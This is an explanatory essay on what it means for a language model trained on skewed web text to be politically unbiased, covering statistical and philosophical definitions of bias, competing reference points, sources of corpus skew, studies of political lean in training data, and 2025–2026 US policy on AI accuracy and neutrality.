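# What "unbiased" should mean for a language model trained on skewed text

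## What "unbiased" is measured against

Researchers who give language models political questionnaires have tended to find a lean, which Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) describes as usually left-libertarian. Many people would call this lean a bias, meaning that it departs from some reference point, either a position or a distribution. Critics disagree about which reference point to use: the text the model learned from, the opinions of the public, the judgement of experts, or a midpoint between opposing sides. The choice matters because text from the web does not represent the population, so a model that copies it faithfully will still look biased when compared with an opinion poll.

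Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train it on a corpus, a body of text taken largely from the web. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training lowers the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. If two thirds of the passages that open in a certain way go on to praise a policy, the best prediction gives praise a probability of two thirds. This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may well continue a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. People write example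 answers for it to imitate, then people (or other models working from written principles) compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The assistant's opinions therefore come partly from the corpus and partly from whoever wrote the examples and rated the answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, point out that either source can introduce bias, often by accident and sometimes on purpose.

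### Bias as departure from a standard

Statisticians have the tidiest definition. Write θ for the quantity someone wants to know and θ̂ for the estimate that a method gives. Then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over many repetitions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning has a bias of two kilograms. A scale that errs by two kilograms in either direction, at random and equally often, has no bias at all, though nobody would want to own it. Bias in this sense is not even always worth removing: the average squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias, so statisticians often accept a little bias in exchange for much less scatter.

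The formula can't be applied until someone specifies θ, the quantity being estimated. Suppose a town newspaper receives a thousand letters about a proposed bypass, and a researcher estimates support by drawing fifty at random. The share in favour among those fifty is an unbiased estimate of the share among all thousand letters. If θ is instead the share of residents in favour, the same estimate is biased by the difference between support among the letters and support among residents.

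In the bypass example, θ exists because residents have views that a good enough survey would find. It is much less obvious what θ is when someone asks a chatbot whether the town *should* build the bypass. Stray discusses an experiment with the same difficulty. In early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models, and afterwards people of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray argues that the shift is not by itself evidence of bias, because sound arguments can also change minds, though it would look like manipulation if the models had left out key facts. Setting θ to "no change in anyone's vote" doesn't solve the problem, since training towards that target would reward a model for hiding good arguments from the people they might persuade.

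Philosophers have tried to say what the statistical notion of bias shares with the everyday one. In *Bias* (2022), Thomas Kelly proposes that a bias is a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The norm may be moral (treat people with respect), practical, or epistemic, meaning about belief (go where the evidence points). The word "systematic" excludes random errors, as the average does in the statistical formula. A referee who guesses at random on close calls is therefore incompetent rather than biased, unlike one who leans towards the home side. The word's history fits this definition. As Kelly recounts, it entered English in the 1500s and was used early on in lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball with lead so that it curved away from a straight line, a standard no one had to argue about.

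The account is attractive partly because it explains why arguments about bias keep repeating without being settled. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, Gabbrielle Johnson explains that people check their own conduct against their own norms, find that it conforms, and conclude that they are unbiased. They then apply the same norms to others, who may not share them, and see bias. In a later article, *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), Kelly uses the account to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one. Someone who wants a chatbot to follow the experts and someone who wants it to follow the voters can keep accusing each other of bias without disagreeing about anything the chatbot wrote.

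The account also has counterexamples. A person who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm, but few would call that a bias. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the case of a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. He is biased by Kelly's definition, but the reviewer thinks he is just bad at his job. Kelly's general defence is that he offers an explication, a more precise concept for theoretical use that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. That seems a fair reply about mispronunciation. The referee is harder to dismiss, because he violates the rulebook while treating the teams equally. A chatbot that understated the strength of the evidence on every question, whichever party this helped, would be in the same position.

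The reviewer also objects that misleading evidence does not make a person biased. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were wrong but not biased, because their beliefs fit the evidence they had. The same issue arises for a base model trained on a skewed corpus. If the model reproduces that corpus exactly, it has made no mistake in learning. Whether its output is biased depends on whether the standard is faithfulness to the corpus or accuracy about the world.

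Philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Kelly allows a harmless sense of the word, as when someone says that a coin is biased; Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. Johnson and Louise Antony give a functional account, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, so people see a shaded disc on a flat page as a bump or a hollow. Learning algorithms need similar assumptions to generalise beyond their training examples. Kelly replies, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), that many standard cases of bias are not best understood in this way. His account is more useful for judging a chatbot's politics. The functional account explains why a system always needs some assumption when the evidence leaves the conclusion open, but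 it cannot tell a developer which assumptions are faults, because that depends on a norm that someone has to specify.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean any deviation from a standard. They stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages differ from women's share of the population. Whether either difference is also a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on facts about how people enter those jobs, which the percentages do not contain. In their machine learning example, a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias as a model of driving in Pittsburgh but a serious one as a model of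 driving in the United States.

Danks and London also claim that a departure from one standard can be right by another. An algorithm that helps to allocate healthcare, for example, will
 shape the future population, so training it on accurate data about an unjust present may prolong the injustice. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they think ought to exist, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Sometimes the standards conflict, as when the law forbids using a fact about a person that helps to predict an outcome. No system can then satisfy both the legal and the statistical standard, because ignoring the fact produces statistical error. Danks and London doubt that the word "unbiased" still has a clear meaning in such a case.

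### One model, four reference points

Language models routinely face this situation with political questions. One example, with invented numbers, is a charge on cars entering the city centre. Among web texts that take a side, 65% favour the charge, as do 45% of the public and 80% of transport specialists. An even split would be 50%. When a developer asks a model about the charge a thousand times, 60% of its answers favour it.

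| Reference point | Share in favour | Model's departure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant web text | 65% | −5 |
| The public | 45% | +15 |
| Specialists | 80% | −20 |
| Even split | 50% | +10 |

A motorist citing a poll may complain that the model's support for a road charge is 15 points too high, while a transport economist complains that it is 20 points too low. Both can have calculated the difference correctly, because they are comparing the model with different baselines.

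If the developer sides with the motorist and retrains the model until it favours the charge in 45% of its answers, the bias relative to public opinion disappears, but the bias relative to the specialists grows from −20 to −35. Siding with the economist instead would leave the model 35 points above the public. Bias is m − r, where m is the model's share and r is a reference point, so any change in m moves all four biases by the same amount. All four could be zero only if the four reference points were equal.

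One compromise is to aim for 62.5%, halfway between the lowest and highest reference points. This keeps the largest departure from any reference point as small as possible, at 17.5 points. But the target depends on first deciding whose views to count. Without the specialists, the best compromise drops to 55%. The even split also differs from the other three percentages, which describe texts or people and which a researcher could measure well or badly. The 50% comes from giving each side an equal share, so if a third position on the charge gained recognition, an even split would become 33% even if nobody had changed their mind.

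### What a reference point governs

The car-charge example covers only the opinion a model states, and many answers to political questions don't state one. Stray asked a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and repeated the question until he had three different answers. One concluded that it was not, another concluded that it might be, and the third set out arguments for each view without taking a side. A critic can ask which views the third answer includes, which it leaves out and how much room it gives each one, but it makes little sense to ask how far that answer is from 45% or 80%.

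The range of views that a model presents therefore needs its own reference point. Fisher and colleagues describe one called "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting every reasonable viewpoint on a question. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer who adopts it has to decide what the word covers.

A reference point may also govern how a model treats people who ask from different sides, which can be seen only by comparing answers. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M(x|K) is the model's answer to question x given information K about the user. If K suggests a conservative and L a progressive, the two should get roughly the same answer. A related test compares how well and how readily the model writes opposing pieces, such as speeches for and against the car charge. Fisher and colleagues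 warn that a model that refuses political requests from only one side may be biased as a system, even though refusing is a way of staying neutral in any one answer.

A model can be unbiased in one of these respects and biased in another. A model that backs the car charge in half of its answers has zero bias measured against a 50% mark, but every person who asks still gets a one-sided reply. A model that never states an opinion can still list five arguments for the charge and one against. A model can also survey the arguments impeccably and still write a persuasive speech for one campaign and a weak one for the other. A definition of "unbiased" therefore needs both a reference point and a statement of which behaviour it applies to.

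The main candidates are these:

- The corpus can serve as its own standard, so that a model is unbiased when its answers reproduce the mix of views in the text it learned from.
- Public opinion is the standard for those who want a model's answers to match the spread of answers that a surveyed population gives.
- Expert judgement would have the model favour what specialists in the subject conclude, in proportion to how far they agree.
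- Even-handedness drops the search for a correct opinion and requires equal depth, quality and willingness in answering requests from opposing sides.
- Stray proposes "maximum equal approval", on which the best answer is the one that the largest equal share of each side would accept as fairly including its view.
- Fisher and colleagues hold that no neutral point exists, and would have developers choose among several approximations according to the setting.

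## How training text comes to differ from the population

A training corpus differs from public opinion because people and companies select text at every step from the population to the finished corpus. If everyone wrote the same amount about politics, and developers trained on all of it, the two would be nearly the same reference point. Survey researchers call part of this problem coverage error, which arises when some of the population had no chance, or less chance, of entering the data. A telephone poll has coverage error when some voters own no telephone. A web corpus leaves out everyone who publishes nothing, and it may include several hundred columns by one newspaper writer.

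### Who writes

Most people write little about politics in public. According to Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, 8% of American adults often discussed politics on social media in June 2025, 33% did so occasionally, and more than half did not do so at all.

Those who do write vary enormously in how much they write. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts through the summer of 2021. The most active quarter wrote 97% of the tweets, and the median for everyone else was zero a month. In 2024, Pew found that the most active quarter of adult TikTok users posted 98% of the public videos. An older Pew study, reported by Courthouse News, found that 6% of users wrote 73% of tweets about national politics.

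This concentration matters mainly if heavy posters think differently from everyone else. On Twitter they were younger than light posters but otherwise fairly similar. The clearer difference is in who posts about politics. Deseret News' *Politics is actually a lot more moderate than social media* describes a Pew survey in which the most conservative and the most liberal Americans were likelier to post about politics than those in between.

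The political lean of social media text depends on the platform and the year, and it need not be to the left. In a May 2025 Morning Consult survey of Americans, Republicans, millennials and men were the most likely to post daily. Pew surveys covered by Baltimore Fishbowl found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X, formerly Twitter, in 2023, but less likely in 2025.

### What crawlers collect

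Social media supplies only part of a corpus. Many developers start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that automated programs have gathered since 2008. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined an early corpus made from it, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus or C4, which holds 365 million English documents from an April 2019 snapshot. The largest source was Google's patent site, and Wikipedia and large news sites also ranked high. Just over half of a sample of pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Server location is only a rough guide to where authors live, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. The imbalance between languages is even greater. The multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens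 of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

The mix of sources affects the attitudes in a corpus. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, the positive share was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles.

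Publishers also influence what crawlers collect, because a website can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for 3,668 news outlets that a rating website had placed on a political scale. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A developer who obeys the files will therefore lose the largest share of neutral outlets and the smallest share of right-leaning ones. Licences restore some of the missing text, since papers such as the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawler but block others.

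There are signs of this shift in FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl. In relative terms, the share of hyperpartisan right-wing content grew by 28.8% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, and the share of hyperpartisan left-wing content grew by 18.6%. The releases may differ for reasons other than blocking.

### What filters keep

Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, so developers filter them. The filters for C4 removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. About a ninth of the English text remained after all the filters.

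Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect to classify the pages, and estimated that the word list removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Largely sexual material made up only about 31% of the removed pages in their sample. The rest included medical, legal and political pages, some of them about same-sex marriage.

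To filter web pages for quality when training its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set (Wikipedia, books and pages that had proved popular on Reddit) from random web text. The classifier scored each new page by how closely it resembled the reference set. The reference set was itself skewed. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative.

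In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. They linked the articles to local census data to see whose writing scored well. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Each effect was small. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees went with a one-point rise in the average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

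When Gururangan and colleagues added Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote to the regression, a county ten points more Republican had a score about 1.1 points lower, and the effects of house prices and rural location were no longer significant. These variables are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects. The researchers thought wealth and geography were the more plausible explanation for differences in student writing. The filter also gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it is hard to defend as a way of selecting more accurate text.

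Since then, developers have differed in whether and how they filter text for quality. *AboutMe* (2024) compares ten filters for quality and English, several of which differ only in the text that counts as high quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists RefinedWeb and Dolma among the corpora made without a quality filter, and treats the value of such filters as an open question.

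### The political content of six training sets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much political lean remains in training corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They chose three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training corpora barely overlap. A lean common to all three therefore could not come from one shared dataset, although it could still come from the web itself. OLMo 3 was the only family with post-training data they could study.

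The random samples contained 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main OLMo corpus, and 200,000 from most of the other corpora, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. "Neutral" covered everything without an evident lean, such as cancer studies and sports reports.

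| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

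Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six sets. Quality filtering is unlikely to be the main reason, because Dolmino 3, which is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, has the lowest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. The ratio is highest in the example answers used in post-training. Words such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" recur in that set's topics, so some of the lean may come from examples of how to handle offensive requests.

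The classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. On 2,923 hand-labelled news articles, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from a Dolma corpus, it identified 89% and 81%. Correcting only for misses, at the rates measured on news articles, would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

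Neutral documents mislabeled as political are harder to correct for. When the classifier assigned a side to a news article, it was right about four times in five. But only 39% of the articles in that test were neutral, compared with about 95% of a pre-training corpus, where the classifier has more chances to mislabel a neutral document. If 950 of 1,000 documents were neutral, and the classifier found 33 of the 50 political ones and mislabeled 2% of the neutral ones (19), only 33 of its 52 political labels would be correct, or 63%. The test on Dolma documents cannot show whether this happens, because it included no neutral documents. It is also unclear whether such errors would raise or lower the ratio, because that depends on whether the classifier more often mistakes neutral web pages for left-wing or right-wing ones.

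Ceron and colleagues also checked where documents came from. Of the documents they could match to one of 94 American news outlets, 80% to 86% came from outlets on the left. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, were on the left by the paper's own labels. A corpus that took equally from every outlet would give almost the same result. The check also counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

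Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they used another classifier to count the documents in support (S) and in opposition (O), and calculated a stance score of (S − O)/(S + O). In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. On law and order, the counts were 705 and 919, for a score of −0.13. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice applications and collected 2,160 answers to each, with varied wording.

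The average correlation between scores in the data and in the models was 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, which was not statistically significant, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after fine-tuning. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of about 0.91 with its data, and it leaned the same way as the later versions. This suggests that pre-training sets the pattern and post-training mostly strengthens it, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

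With only eight issues, the correlations are very uncertain. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The corpora are also so similar that a model's stances will match data it never saw. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 have a correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's stances must have a correlation of at least 0.70 with Dolma 3, which played no part in its training. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it would be just as high if a model's stances were all half as strong as those in its data. Better evidence would come from changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether its opinions changed.

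Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what is in the data, so that other people can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They do not conclude that developers should aim for an even split, since giving every opinion an equal chance, they argue, could mean including defences of Nazism.

### Why more text does not cure the skew

A corpus of trillions of words can still misrepresent the population, as a very large poll did in 1936. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, had picked the winner of the previous five presidential elections, and its editors were confident that so large a poll could not be badly wrong. They posted about ten million ballots, largely to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. Some 2.4 million came back, with about 41% for Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 61% of the vote. People with telephones and cars were richer than average,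 and Roosevelt's opponents also seem to have been keener to reply.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average opinion in the data minus the average in the population. Here f is the share of the population included in the data, ρ is the correlation between being included and holding the opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question.

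To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's opinion. The average opinion in the data is the population average of R × G, divided by f, so the error equals the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded opinions are the ones people really hold.

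Suppose a dataset includes 2.6 million of a country's 260 million adults, so f is 1%, and adults split evenly on some question. If supporters are slightly easier to reach, so that the dataset includes 1.05% of them and 0.95% of opponents, ρ is about 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so support is 52.5% in the data but 50% in the population. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by the same amount, since its standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025.

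Someone who treated the 2.6 million as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, but the estimate would be off by about 80 times that. Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His value for ρ is realistic, since he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Trump and saying so in a large 2016 survey. The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 was far worse. About 45 million people voted that year, so its ρ was roughly −0.1, and its 2.4 million ballots were about as accurate as a random sample of six people.

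Random sampling works because it makes ρ, the correlation between whether a person is included in the data and the value being measured, very small. In a population of 260 million, it is typically around 0.00006. When people select themselves, adding more of them does not reduce ρ. If ρ were 0.05, data on 130 million adults, half the population, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

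A survey counts each person once, whereas a corpus counts authors in proportion to how much of their text it contains. Meng gives a version of the formula for unequal weights:

error = ρ′ × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

Here ρ′ is the correlation between a person's opinion and the amount of text they contributed, with most people contributing none. CV is the standard deviation of the contributors' amounts divided by their mean. Suppose the 2.6 million adults write as unevenly as Pew's Twitter users did, with a quarter of them producing 97% of the text and the rest producing 3%. If people within each group write equal amounts, CV² is about 2.8. If ρ′ is still 0.005, the error grows from 2.5 points to 4.8, and the data are only as accurate as a random sample of a little over 100 people.

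The correlation may well change too, because the people who write most tend to have stronger views. If the extremes on both sides write equally often, their opinions can cancel out, so the average stays close to the population's even though moderate opinions almost disappear from the text. The formula would not reveal that loss because it measures only the error in the average.

Survey researchers can reduce ρ by post-stratification, which means reweighting groups so that their shares match those in the population, but they need to know which group each respondent belongs to. Dodge and colleagues point out that web pages often lack such information about their authors. For some text, such as the patents in C4 that software translated into English, it hardly makes sense to ask whose opinion it represents.

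## Leaving the model as the data made it

A developer could accept that a corpus is skewed and still leave the model as trained, on the view that bias is whatever the developer adds afterwards.

The best argument for leaving the model alone is that adjusting it lets a small group of employees at one company override what millions of people wrote without a common plan. If a company trains its model to favour the car charge less often than web texts do, it replaces what people wrote with its own opinion of what they should have written. Its employees may be mistaken, or may share a political outlook, and the public cannot vote them out.

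Fidelity to the training text is a clear target. Anyone with access to the text can count how often it supports a policy and compare that with the model's answers, without first deciding whether the policy is a good idea. Some people also need a faithful model. A historian studying how newspapers described working women in the 1950s would have little use for a model whose developer had removed the prejudice.

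The remaining argument is about honesty. People who ask a chatbot a question may assume its developer built it to get the answer right. If the developer has quietly trained it to lean one way, those people don't know to allow for that.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, made the argument about honesty a legal one. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI systems.

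The theory starts from advertising, in which companies have claimed, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the Commission's examples include Anthropic calling its model Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calling its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Commission also cites a finding, attributed to Anthropic, that more than 90% of the time people accept AI outputs without further checking. It infers that consumers reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its system towards another goal without saying so is therefore likely to deceive them.

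In the Commission's main example, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, a developer secretly trains a model to answer a factual question with "ideologically motivated distortions" to correct what the developer believes are historical injustices. Deception must also be material, meaning that it affects what consumers do. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the Commission thinks this condition is met because people may pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers.

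The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and invited comments until 31 July. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not be law, because it would only state how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

The Commission's argument is narrower than the phrase "suppression of accuracy", which suggests that a model is accurate until someone interferes with it. The lawyer Bilal Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the Commission accepts that AI systems only "strive for" complete accuracy and usually pursue several objectives at once. Sayyed also notes that it exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical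 limits. Given these concessions, an unadjusted model can be wrong without deceiving anyone in the legal sense, since the standard is what users expect rather than what the corpus contains.

The Commission assumes that steering makes a model worse. Its test, as ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes it, is whether a company has deliberately made its system's answers worse "in service of another objective". If "worse" means worse than the best the company could have built, knowingly leaving a skew in place might be deceptive too, but the examples that commenters quote all concern something a company adds. President Trump went further in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which told the FTC to issue the statement. In referring to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", he assumed that the outputs were truthful before anyone changed them.

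The state law he had in mind was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn it, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. In May Colorado replaced the act with rules on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027, but the FTC argues in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

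The Commission objects that Colorado's law presses companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning uneven results for groups such as races or sexes, whether or not anyone intended them. A company might change accurate outputs to even out the results while still advertising accuracy. The Commission argues that this would deceive customers and that obeying the state would be no defence. It concludes that federal law overrides Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

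Sayyed replies that a company can remove the conflict by telling people what it has done, which the FTC allows. The company would have to make clear that it designed the system to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". The notice would have to be prominent and persistent, not buried in the terms of service, and more so the further the system departs from what people expect. Steptoe, however, finds little guidance on what wording would be enough.

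Once the proposal allows disclosure, a developer could aim for public opinion, expert judgement or an even split, as long as it told users so clearly enough. The theory therefore supports openness about the reference point but gives no reason to prefer the corpus to other reference points.

Users' expectation of accuracy can even count against leaving the corpus alone. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, supports the proposal but complains that it overlooks foreign governments. State-controlled outlets publish large amounts of text without paywalls, some of it written to influence what models learn and retrieve. Users who expect accuracy would want to know about that influence too, even though no developer put it there.

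All of this depends on what users expect, and the evidence is poor. Sayyed observes that the 90% figure may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think developers train them to do. They might equally expect a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. He also thinks much of the quoted advertising is puffery, which the law assumes nobody takes literally, and he would want surveys. The Commission exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits, though these also frustrate users' wishes. He argues that the exemptions have no basis in the theory without evidence that people expect those limits but not others.

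Enforcement would also weaken the argument about who gets to decide, because keeping a company's judgement out of a model would require a government agency to judge which adjustments are ideological. Groups that seldom agree have objected. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) endorses the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing". In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that a future FTC could use the same power over what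 models tell people about climate science or vaccines.

### The ban on intended bias

The US government has also set a standard for the language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on how agencies should apply the order.

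The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the models' outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. This exception resembles the FTC's allowance for disclosure.

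Vought requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Every vendor must supply basic documents about the model, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how it was trained and tested. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's question), content filters and the results of bias tests. The agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

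The ban covers only judgements that a developer encodes intentionally, so it does not reach skew that a model inherits from its data by accident. Suppose one developer's corpus favours the car charge 65 to 35, and the developer leaves the model at 65%. A rival starts with an evenly divided corpus and trains its model up to 65% because it wants the charge to pass. Users of the two models get the same answers, but only the rival has intentionally encoded a judgement.

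A developer that tries to remove such skew takes more risk than one that does nothing. To bring the model down from 65% to 50%, it has to decide that an even split is the right target, and the charge's supporters could call that decision ideological. On questions of opinion, a test of intention therefore makes whatever slant the model learned from the corpus the default, even though the order's drafters never had to argue that the corpus was fair.

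There are still good reasons to care about intention. A rule against deliberate bias doesn't require measuring the political centre, and investigators can look for evidence of purpose in training examples, system prompts and internal messages. Most people would also think worse of the rival in the example, since it set out to influence them. But this is a judgement about the developer's conduct, and a user can't infer from it how far the answers lean.

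The distinction is also hard to maintain once a developer has measured the skew. The 65% is an accident until then, but releasing the model unchanged afterwards is a decision, even if it is perhaps not an attempt to promote the charge. A strict test of intention could therefore reward developers for not measuring the skew. Vought reduces that incentive by letting agencies ask for the results of bias tests, which detect a lean whatever its cause.

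Other parts of the order cover more than the ban does. The truth-seeking principle has no intent requirement, so a model that repeats a popular falsehood from its corpus violates it. An agency could also read the demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" as covering slant inherited from training data. But the order doesn't define neutral, so an agency that read it this way would have to choose its own reference point.

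### Whether an unadjusted model exists

Many commenters on the FTC proposal argue that developers cannot leave a model as the data made it. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by her counterparts in 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that AI outputs "are not inherently neutral" because companies shape them by choosing the training data and tuning the model, and because each source of information brings its own biases. ZwillGen calls the whole process "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down".

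The filtering of C4 supports this. Someone chose the list of "bad" words used to drop pages. Without that list, the corpus would have been different, and so would a model that faithfully reproduced it.

Post-training involves choices too, since somebody has to write or select the example answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation stress that no stage of the process is purely factual or mechanical. A developer could try to leave politics out of the examples, but the model may still apply habits learned from other subjects to political questions, such as how readily it qualifies a claim.

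Even a perfect base model would not reproduce the corpus at every setting. Developers choose a number called the temperature, T, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest continuations. Suppose the model must answer yes or no, and has learned that yes has a probability p. The share of yes answers it gives is then

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 65% and the temperature T is 1, the model answers yes 65% of the time, matching the share in the corpus. At T = 0.5 it answers yes about 78% of the time, and as T approaches zero the share approaches 100%. A developer might choose a low temperature to make answers more consistent, without thinking about politics, but it would still turn a modest majority in the text into near-unanimity in the answers.

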